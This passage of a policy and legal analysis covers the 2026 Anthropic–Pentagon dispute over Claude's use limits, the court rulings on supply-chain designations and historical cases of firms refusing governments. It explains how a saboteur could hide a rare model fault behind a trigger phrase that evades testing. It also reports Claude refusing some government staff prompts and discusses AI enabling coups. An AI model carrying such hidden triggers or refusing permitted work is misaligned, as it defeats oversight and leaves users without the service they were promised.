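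Michael later explained two of these points in court declarations. The "approval role" referred to a meeting on 4 December. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon there that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either of the two limits. The questions about an operation came from an unnamed Anthropic executive, who had raised them with a company that supplied software to the military. The court papers do not name the operation, but press reports linked the exchange to the January 2026 raid in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The California court found nothing to show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law or the morality of the raid. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

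The Pentagon had good reason to dislike the idea, because a commander cannot reasonably phone a supplier for permission in the middle of an attack. But the call would have been needed only for uses the contract already prohibited. Anthropic was offering an impractical way to get exceptions to its limits, and was not asking to approve ordinary operations.

### What Anthropic could see and change

Michael was wrong that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Anthropic hands over a finished model, and the Pentagon or one of its main contractors runs it. After that, the company cannot see what users type, alter the model or shut it down, and the model does not change by itself. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

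The government gradually dropped this argument. On 17 March Michael told the California court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later, in his second declaration, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and that the department worried Anthropic might secretly build its own moral and policy judgements into a model before delivering it.

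This is a more serious concern, because the Pentagon would probably keep needing new models. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model rather than issue a small patch, as it could for ordinary software. The Pentagon can reject the new model and keep the old one, but the old one will soon fall behind its competitors. If the military builds Claude into its systems, it will come to depend on models that Anthropic has not yet trained.

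The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new model before approving it, which works well for common faults. If a model misbehaves on one request in a thousand, 10,000 test requests will almost certainly reveal it. But if it misbehaves on one request in a million, the same tests have only about a 1% chance of catching the fault. If they miss it, it would appear about ten times in 10 million requests from real users. A saboteur could make the fault even harder to find by making it appear only after a phrase that no tester would think to try.

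The difficulty applies equally to models from OpenAI, Google and every other developer. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model. Its case against Anthropic specifically therefore depended on officials' distrust of the company and on whether the law lets them exclude a supplier for that reason.

### Two laws for excluding a supplier

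Hegseth relied on two laws with similar wording. Congress passed the first, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, after becoming concerned in 2010 that global supply chains had left military systems open to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and agencies across the government can use it.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
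| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| To what end | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system's use | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the use of the product or its information |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology more generally |
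| What the official must find | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice | An explanation to congressional committees | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond before the decision, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
| Where a supplier can challenge it | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |

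Because of the last row of the table, Anthropic had to bring two cases. It filed both on 9 March, one in the federal district court in San Francisco and the other in the appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin suspended the February orders and the Section 3252 designation on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

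Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it. Qwest's former chief executive had made a similar claim but never produced an official document to support it. Anthropic had considerable evidence in the officials' own words. Michael had listed the company's conduct in the press among his reasons, Hegseth had accused it of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal", and Trump had called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs".

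The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin did not believe this, because the two limits had been in place for two years while officials cleared the company and praised its work. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. This timing is not conclusive, since the negotiations were breaking down during the same weeks. But the February orders were so broad that they are difficult to explain as a response to a contract dispute. Even the housing finance regulator stopped using Claude, although its use of the model did not expose soldiers to an unreliable weapon.

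Lin also held that the Fifth Amendment's due process guarantee required the government to warn Anthropic and hear its response before acting. The company saw the reasons for its designation only after it sued. If Michael had shown Anthropic his memo first, the company could have explained that it had no way to switch Claude off.

Lin read "adversary", "sabotage" and "subvert" in Section 3252 as referring to covert acts, such as planting malicious code, rather than to a company openly insisting on a contract term. She thought the government's reading would let the secretary designate any supplier he found too arrogant or difficult to trust.

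Hegseth had also failed to follow the required procedure. He stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but there was no evidence that anyone had considered one, and he did not discuss any in his six letters to congressional committees. The Pentagon's rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

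Lin concluded that the security explanation appeared to be a pretext. She cited Michael's email of 4 March and the government's later interest in Mythos, a more powerful Anthropic model announced in April. White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, and the NSA had reportedly begun using it. It would be odd for the government to seek a new model from a company it seriously suspected of planning sabotage.

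But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim steps. She also left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

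### The appeals court's ruling

The appeals court had been less sympathetic from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. The judges noted in that order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), that the military had used Claude in connection with its operations since 2024. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military AI purchases during a war.

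At the hearing in May, two of the three judges seemed to think Claude's unpredictability was reason enough for concern. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas saying that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

On 25 September they ruled for the government by two votes to one. In the majority opinion, Katsas held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude's "continued integration" into its systems was a risk covered by the 2018 act. He gave three main reasons:

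- Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to stop it from doing certain things.
- These restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users more than once.
- A dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

The phrase "continued integration" helps explain why Anthropic was excluded even though it had no access to deployed models. Claude's restrictions come from its training, so they are already in a model when the Pentagon receives it, and Anthropic would decide what to put in the next model.

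Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. He held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and its reasons, and had given the company a fair chance to contest them. On retaliation, he held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it supported more regulation of AI.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the act's definition of a supply-chain risk. That was the majority's position, so the summary is probably missing a "not". Bloomberg Government reported that Henderson had also strongly criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing.

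### Where the two rulings conflict

Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. Lin's decision removed the government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the Section 3252 designation. The appeals court left the Section 4713 exclusion in place. So a civilian agency may buy Claude and the software firm may use it for supermarkets, but the firm may not put it in the Army's maintenance program.

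The courts' views of the Pentagon's motive are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government was punishing criticism, while Katsas found that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal to accept its terms. Yet Hegseth made both designations on the same day, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court, like Lin, relied largely on an under secretary's memo for the Pentagon's reasons.

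The courts differed partly because they had different actions before them. Lin reviewed the orders of 27 February, which reached agencies and companies with no connection to the military. The Section 4713 exclusion was narrower, so it was easier to defend as a purchasing decision. The judges also focused on different kinds of speech. Katsas contrasted the contract dispute with Anthropic's support for AI regulation, while Lin was mainly concerned with the company's public criticism of the Pentagon's demands. Criticism of a contract term is difficult to separate from a refusal to accept it, and Michael objected to both in his memo. Lin has the stronger argument on the February orders. The narrower exclusion is a closer case, because the Pentagon would probably have wanted another supplier even if Anthropic had never spoken to the press. But wanting another supplier does not explain why the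 Pentagon had to call Anthropic a security risk when it could have let the contract end.

The two courts also disagreed about notice. Lin relied partly on an August decision by the same appeals court. In that case, officials had not shown a particular need for urgency, so the court held that the Pentagon should have heard from Hesai, a Chinese technology company, before labelling it a "Chinese military company". Section 4713 expressly allows officials to delay notice for urgent reasons, whereas Section 3252 has no equivalent rule about notice to suppliers. But the constitutional guarantee of due process applies to both.

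The Pentagon's claim of urgency is weak. It gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and was still negotiating with Anthropic after Hegseth signed the designations. Its best answer is that nobody can safely remove software from military systems overnight during a war, and that it needed to stop contractors from building Claude into anything else in the meantime. Even so, giving Anthropic a few days to respond would have posed little danger, since the company could not interfere with the models already in use.

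The hardest legal question is whether training a model can count as "manipulating" it. Katsas described how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution of principles on matters such as privacy and avoiding harm. He quoted Amodei as saying that this gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". If this training counts as manipulation, a developer could create a supply-chain risk by making its product the way it always has.

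For comparison, if a lorry manufacturer mentions a speed limiter in the manual, an army that wants faster lorries can buy them elsewhere, and few people would say that the manufacturer had manipulated its design. Many more would say so if it had hidden the limiter. The other acts listed in Section 4713, such as sabotage and extracting data, are also hostile or secret. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words suggest that it had different threats in mind.

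The majority has a reasonable textual argument. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" and "manipulate" where the earlier law said "adversary" and "subvert", and courts normally assume such changes matter. Claude also differs from the lorry because no manual can list everything it will refuse, since it applies broad principles to new situations and may refuse a request that neither side foresaw. This happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, where Claude rejected some prompts from staff. Lin gave the incident little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

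The narrower reading still seems better. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so the broad reading would let an agency exclude any of them. The phrase "any person" can cover a friendly American company that secretly tampers with its product without covering one that explains its restrictions to the customer. An agency that finds those restrictions unacceptable can buy something else without using a special security law.

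### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, either with the same three judges or with the full court (en banc). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions and with Lin's. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic warned that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

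The court had not decided on the petition by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample and full-court rehearings are rare, but the disagreement with Lin gives the judges a better reason than usual to grant one. If they do, they will ordinarily set aside the September ruling and decide the case afresh. If they refuse, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear it.

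### The costs to Anthropic and to the government

Anthropic told the California court that the orders, if they took full effect, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50% to 100%. It expected to lose several billion dollars in 2026. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, so most of the loss would have come from other customers.

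Some of those customers reacted before Lin suspended the orders. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to weapons. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew that spring, but Lin had suspended the orders by then, so the growth does not show what the full ban would have done.

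The narrower exclusion that survived can still discourage customers outside the military. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. This can be sensible even for a firm that may legally keep using some of them. Suppose a contractor makes a $50 million profit from Pentagon work and saves $1 million by using Claude for its other customers. If there is a 3% chance that an employee will use Claude on the wrong project and lose the firm its military work, the expected loss is $1.5 million. The firm would do better to drop Claude, as Hegseth had ordered it to do without the power to issue that order.

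After excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon no longer had to worry about the company's two limits, and other suppliers saw what might happen if they insisted on similar ones. But the Pentagon gave up a model that Hegseth himself had praised, and its staff had to find and remove Claude throughout the department. Trade associations told the California court that their members were having to redesign products that contained Claude. These firms may eventually pass some of the cost on to the government through higher prices.

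Suppliers may also become more reluctant to bid or to speak frankly. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the appeals ruling has broadened the meaning of "supply chain risk" and increased uncertainty for contractors. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, so it is not neutral, but its concern is reasonable. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. A supplier that has seen how the Pentagon responded might withhold a similar warning, and the military could then discover the fault in combat.

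## Arguments about who should hold control, tested against the cases

The courts that reviewed Anthropic's exclusion decided whether officials had obeyed two purchasing laws and the Constitution. They did not have to decide who should set limits on a technology like Claude. Some people would let elected governments decide about every lawful use, some would let makers restrict their own products, and some would have legislatures write the rules. Others value firms for taking surveillance disputes to court, and some want the state to own or direct the most powerful systems.

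### Ten government demands

The table compares ten occasions when a government wanted something from a private firm. "Legal power" means a power that officials used or threatened to use.

| Firm and demand | Substitute suppliers | Legal power | Firm's technical control | Publicity at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford: build Merlin engines, 1940 | Packard | None | None once it handed over the drawings | High | Refused the British share; Packard built the engines |
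| DuPont: build and run plutonium plants, 1942 | None, according to Groves | None | Ran the plant | Secret | Agreed on its own terms, left in 1946 |
| Telegraph companies: copy international telegrams, 1945 | None for each company's traffic | None, only assurances | Held the messages | Secret | Helped for decades |
| Qwest: hand over call records, 2001 | None for its own customers | None | Held the records | Secret until 2006 | Refused, by its former chief executive's account |
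| Yahoo: help monitor people abroad, 2007 | None for its own users | Directives and threatened fines | Held the messages | Secret | Lost in court and complied |
| Drug makers: let prisons buy drugs for executions, from 2011 | Compounding pharmacies, other drugs | None | Controlled distribution | High | Refused; some states stopped executions for years |
| Apple: write software to unlock an iPhone, 2016 | An outside party with another method | Disputed court order | Held the signing key | High | Refused; the FBI got in without it |
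| Google: keep analysing drone video, 2018 | Palantir and others | None | Little after delivery | High | Left; the project grew |
| SpaceX: extend Starlink to Crimea, 2022 | None comparable | None | Could grant or deny coverage | Secret | Refused |
| Anthropic: allow all lawful uses, 2026 | Several, of uncertain quality | Production order threatened, exclusion laws used | None after delivery | High | Refused; the Pentagon excluded it |

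A firm can refuse a government effectively when it has technical control and no one else can supply what the government wants, but a firm in that position may still choose to help. When Ford, Apple and Google refused, the government got what it wanted from someone else. The clearest cases of a refusal that held are Qwest and SpaceX. Each controlled something that no other company could supply, and no official used a legal power to compel it. The telegraph companies were in the same position in 1945 and helped anyway.

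### Quiet cooperation and the historical record

All five firms or industries whose disputes were public at the time refused at least part of what the government wanted. Of the five that dealt with the government in secret, only Qwest and SpaceX refused outright and kept refusing. Publicity may well encourage firms to resist, since customers and employees can reward them for it. But the pattern could also come from how historians learn about these cases.

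Suppose agencies make 100 requests, and firms refuse 10 and grant 90. Eight refusals become public, because the firms announce them or end up in court, but only nine agreements do. A historian who finds all 17 public cases will think firms refuse almost half of all requests, when they actually refuse one in ten.

The history of cryptography offers some evidence of this. Leung found that well-known consumer companies such as Apple and Google publicly resisted the NSA, while less visible service providers and network operators supplied it with user data. SHAMROCK lasted 30 years before senators exposed it, and Yahoo could not identify itself for five years after its case. Some refusals are never made public either, as when a firm does not bid. But cooperation is probably undercounted more than refusal, because both sides usually want to keep it private.

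The cooperation that becomes public is also unrepresentative. Investigators and leakers look for abuses, so a telephone company that helped stop a bombing is less likely to appear in the record than one that helped spy on protesters. The ten cases can therefore show how control works and what can go wrong, but not how often firms refuse or how often secret cooperation does harm.

### Letting elected governments decide

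Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but not a supplier's chief executive. Officials also see intelligence that suppliers do not. From this, Thayer argues that a company cannot reasonably expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". His institute, the only outside group to file a brief supporting the government in the appeals court, adds that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can be an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to accept much of this. Tillipman reports that he told his staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

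The reported shutdown at Kherson is good evidence for Thayer's view. But an army that knows a supplier's limit before signing can look for another supplier for the prohibited work, whereas soldiers may be left without something they rely on if the supplier cuts off service during an operation. The word "veto" fits a supplier that can cut off service this way. Anthropic could only state a condition, since it had no way to interfere with Claude after delivery.

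Thayer could reply that the army will find a firm's condition harder to escape once it depends on the firm's lorries. According to a *Washington Post* report that Tillipman cites, commanders relied on Claude so heavily that if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep the model until it found a replacement. This dependence gave Anthropic some leverage, but it also gave officials a reason to override the company.

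A bigger weakness in Thayer's argument is its reliance on the word "lawful". The officials who want to use a technology usually decide first whether the law allows it, and if the use is secret, they may go unchallenged for years. SHAMROCK ran for decades without a warrant, and voters could not hold anyone responsible for a programme they had never heard of. It was also difficult to hold anyone responsible for the Starshield speed limit in October 2026, when no official would admit to ordering it.

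Thayer's argument is therefore strongest for decisions that the public can trace to an official and a court can review in time to matter. It is much weaker for secret surveillance of a government's own citizens, one of the two uses Anthropic wanted to exclude.

### Letting makers set limits

Anthropic's defenders appeal partly to the company's knowledge and partly to its right to decide what it takes part in, and these two reasons support different kinds of limits.

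A maker often knows best where its product will fail. At Hanford, DuPont's engineers insisted on about 500 more fuel channels than the Chicago physicists had planned, and the first reactor turned out to need them to reach full power. Anthropic made a similar kind of claim when it warned that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The military should want to hear such warnings, which it can test.

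But this knowledge does not extend to every question about use. Musk knew how Starlink worked, but that gave him no special insight into whether Russia would escalate the war if Ukraine attacked the Russian fleet. Drug makers knew what their anaesthetics did, but they objected to executions on moral grounds. Anthropic's limit on surveillance was mostly a judgement about privacy and outdated laws, and its engineers have no better claim to settle that than anyone else.

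The company's better argument for the surveillance limit is that people and firms may decline to take part in something they think is wrong. If they do take part, they might also have to pay for the consequences, as Hercules did over Agent Orange. A firm facing that risk has a reasonable claim to some say over the product, or at least to an indemnity.

TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four technology associations filed to support Anthropic in the appeals court, makes a more limited case. The associations argue that the government turned a dispute over commercial terms into a security finding, and that companies will reconsider government work if officials can do this whenever negotiations fail. They also argue that the First Amendment protects Anthropic from having to alter an "expressive product" and from punishment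 for its views. Neither argument depends on whether Anthropic chose the right limits. Together they persuasively defend a firm's freedom to negotiate and walk away, but they leave the government equally free to reject the firm's terms and buy elsewhere.

Limits set by makers also last only as long as the makers want them to. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons and dropped the promise in 2025. The promise covered one company for less than seven years, while its competitors remained free to build autonomous weapons.

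### Having legislatures write the rules

Rozenshtein argues that Congress, rather than the Pentagon or Anthropic, should decide how the military may use AI. He thinks that if Congress had already set rules for autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would probably have been much more comfortable selling to the military, and Hegseth would have had no reason to threaten it with the Defense Production Act. Tillipman reaches a similar conclusion from procurement law. A supplier's last resort is to end its contract, and by then the use it objected to has already happened. The Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes bind the government whatever a contract says, so she wants Congress and the courts to decide how they apply to AI.

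Some of the older cases support them. CALEA, which was a law, outlasted the voluntary Clipper chip. San Francisco's ban on police face recognition covered every supplier, while Amazon's refusal to supply police applied only to its own software.

But legislatures often do not act. Congress did not write the face recognition rules Amazon had hoped for. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, blames congressional inaction for leaving technology companies to regulate themselves over the past decade. He is a senator with his own AI bill, but Congress's record supports his claim. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

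A statute also doesn't always restrain the government. In 2008 Congress protected the phone carriers that had helped President Bush bypass an earlier surveillance law from lawsuits over that help. Statutes also need interpretation, as shown by the argument over whether Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it. Even so, a statute binds every supplier, and the case for letting firms negotiate their own limits applies mainly until one passes.

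### Three AI bills before Congress

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three main bills on advanced AI, one of them still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The bills differ mainly in how much control the companies would keep.

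Of the three bills, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would leave AI firms with the most control. Independent organisations would evaluate their models, but the bill would set no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version with Republican support was meant to prevent a patchwork of state laws by setting uniform national rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version, like the other two bills, would leave stronger state laws in place.

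Under Schiff's MONITOR Act, independent organisations would again do the evaluations, but a company could not release an advanced model until a government regulator approved it.

The SAFE AI Act would involve the government most deeply in the companies' work. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before they are used, even internally. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could make a company limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or keep people meaningfully involved in its research. Jacobs, a sponsor, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state rules in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

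These bills mainly govern which models companies may build and release, so they would do little to settle the dispute over what the Pentagon may do with a model it has bought. The SAFE AI Act could affect that dispute indirectly, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If that liability covered models the government uses, developers would have a much stronger reason to insist on limits on their use.

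### Firms as a check on surveillance

In a 2018 law review article, Rozenshtein argued that the companies he calls surveillance intermediaries restrain the government in three ways. They can insist on proper legal procedure and go to court, design their products to make surveillance harder, or rally the public and Congress. The targets of secret surveillance cannot do this for themselves because they do not know about it, and few could afford the lawyers if they did.

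He was more doubtful about product design than about the other methods. A company that goes to court or lobbies Congress leaves the decision to judges or lawmakers, but one that encrypts its customers' messages and keeps no keys may block a search that a judge has already approved. This distinction clarifies some of the argument about Apple, which did both. Apple challenged the FBI's demand for new software in court, leaving the decision to a judge, although the government withdrew before the hearing. But no court or legislature had a say when Apple designed iOS 8 so that it could no longer extract the data.

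Yahoo's case is the best example of the check working. The company made a court consider its users' rights, and although it lost, the judges had to give reasons. Apple's second challenge in Britain led a tribunal to confirm publicly, in November 2026, that the company had received a secret notice. Qwest asked the NSA to get a court's approval and, according to the newspaper's sources, the NSA refused.

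But the check works only if the firm wants to use it. The telegraph companies never challenged SHAMROCK in court, although their own lawyers had advised them not to take part. Immunity for firms that cooperate and fines for firms that resist make a challenge even less likely. One partial remedy is the panel of outside lawyers that the FISA court has had since 2015. They can argue for privacy in significant cases, so the court need not rely entirely on a company to oppose the government.

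Rozenshtein's argument is also harder to apply to weapons. Courts regularly decide whether a search was legal, but they are very reluctant to review a military operation. Even Anthropic's lawsuits were about the company's punishment, and neither court ruled on whether the Pentagon could lawfully use Claude for the purposes Anthropic wanted to exclude.

### State ownership and direction

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, that the US government would and should take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thought a startup could not protect such a system from foreign spies, and something so dangerous needed a proper chain of command. Companies might still do much of the work as contractors. If AI becomes as important to a country's survival as nuclear weapons, it seems strange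 to leave it to firms that answer to their investors.

The atomic monopoly is the closest precedent, but it supports his argument only to a limited extent. It did not keep the secrets from Soviet spies, it still depended on private contractors, and within eight years Congress had let firms back into the industry. Far more businesses already use AI than wanted a reactor in 1954, so an AI monopoly would be harder to impose and more costly to keep.

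The main reply to Aschenbrenner is that state ownership would concentrate too much power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that leaders have always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse an illegal order. AI systems that can replace soldiers and officials would remove that protection.

Under SHAMROCK, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. If one analyst can read 10,000 a month, the job takes 15 people, and reading a hundred times as many messages takes 1,500. Suppose each analyst independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the programme in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 1.5% with 15 analysts and 78% with 1,500. If an AI system did the larger job under 15 supervisors, the chance would fall back to about 1.5%. If the state owned both the AI system and the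 network, there would also be no private firm to ask whether there was a court order, as Qwest did.

Private ownership can concentrate power too, as Musk's control of Starlink did, and Davidson and his colleagues worry about the heads of AI companies as well as heads of state. This favours having the state direct firms without owning them, as it would under the MONITOR Act. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, and they report that the White House's AI task force has given the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

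An official who can block a model's release can use that power to bargain over other things, so licensing alone is not a complete answer. Hegseth had to stretch a supply-chain law to punish Anthropic for its contract terms, whereas an official in charge of licences could delay the company's next model. A licensing law would need to limit the grounds for refusal and allow a quick appeal to a court, or it would give the government most of the control that comes with ownership.

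### Leung's model and its predictions

In her 2019 thesis, Leung asked who was likely to gain control, not who ought to have it. She modelled how the state, firms and researchers deal with one another as a technology matures. The state wants economic growth, military strength and protection from misuse. Firms want profit, and researchers want to pursue their research. What each can do depends on research funding, the ability to innovate, the law and public concern.

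In her first phase, researchers make the basic discoveries and the state pays for most of the work. In the second, firms see a market, take over the funding and spread the technology around the world, while the armed forces start to want it. The third phase often starts with a sudden event, such as a serious misuse. A few firms dominate, and the state depends on them for the best technology but also tries harder to stop it from reaching rivals.

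Leung tested the model on aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States:

- Aerospace began as a military technology, and the government remained its main customer. Officials therefore kept more power than she had expected, and firms faced little public criticism for selling to them.
- Biotechnology had civilian origins. Private money poured in after the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living organism in 1980, and the law tightened after someone posted anthrax to journalists and senators in 2001.
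- In cryptography, the NSA tried to control researchers and then products. Companies eventually won looser export rules, although some went on helping the agency quietly.

Research funding moved from the state to firms in all three cases, as Leung had expected. Other parts of the model fit the cases less well. Firms faced a clear public backlash for working with the state only in cryptography, and researchers clashed with firms over ethics only in biotechnology, mainly about patents. Leung attributed the mismatches to whether a technology had military origins, whether the state was an essential customer and how visible the firms were to the public.

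These explanations are plausible, but the three cases are a weak test of them because she also used the cases to refine the model. She left out nuclear technology because it has too few general uses. The exclusion suited her purpose, but it removed the case in which the American state kept the most control.

AI is a fairer test because she made her predictions about it in advance. Her most successful prediction was that the government would use export controls to keep American AI from its rivals, that firms would object, and that the controls would work poorly on software. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It added a rule covering the most advanced models in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply. Nvidia has resisted several of the chip controls, and in December 2026 lawmakers questioned its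 chief executive about chips allegedly diverted to China.

Leung also predicted that AI firms would divide into those willing to work with the state and those that refused on ethical grounds. She expected the willing ones to be mostly less visible firms and established defence contractors. She was right that the Pentagon would find sellers, but wrong about which ones. By May 2026 they included Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, some of the best-known companies in the world. The industry divided mainly over the terms of sale rather than over whether to sell. Even Anthropic wanted to sell to the military and objected only to two uses.

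Leung's prediction that researchers would lose influence looks mostly right. Google's abandoned pledge is the clearest sign, and the NSA's reported request to pause cryptography research fits her expectation that security concerns would restrict what researchers could do and share. Employees still had some power in 2026. According to Tillipman, a letter from hundreds of them at OpenAI and Google helped push OpenAI to amend its contract. Leung had warned that AI researchers might be unusually well organised.

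The least accurate prediction so far is that legislation would increasingly constrain AI firms. California passed a safety and transparency law for the largest developers in 2025, but none of the three federal bills had become law by early December 2026. Leung was right that firms would come under more pressure to serve national defence. That pressure came mostly from contract terms, threats and a purchasing law that Congress had written to address other dangers.
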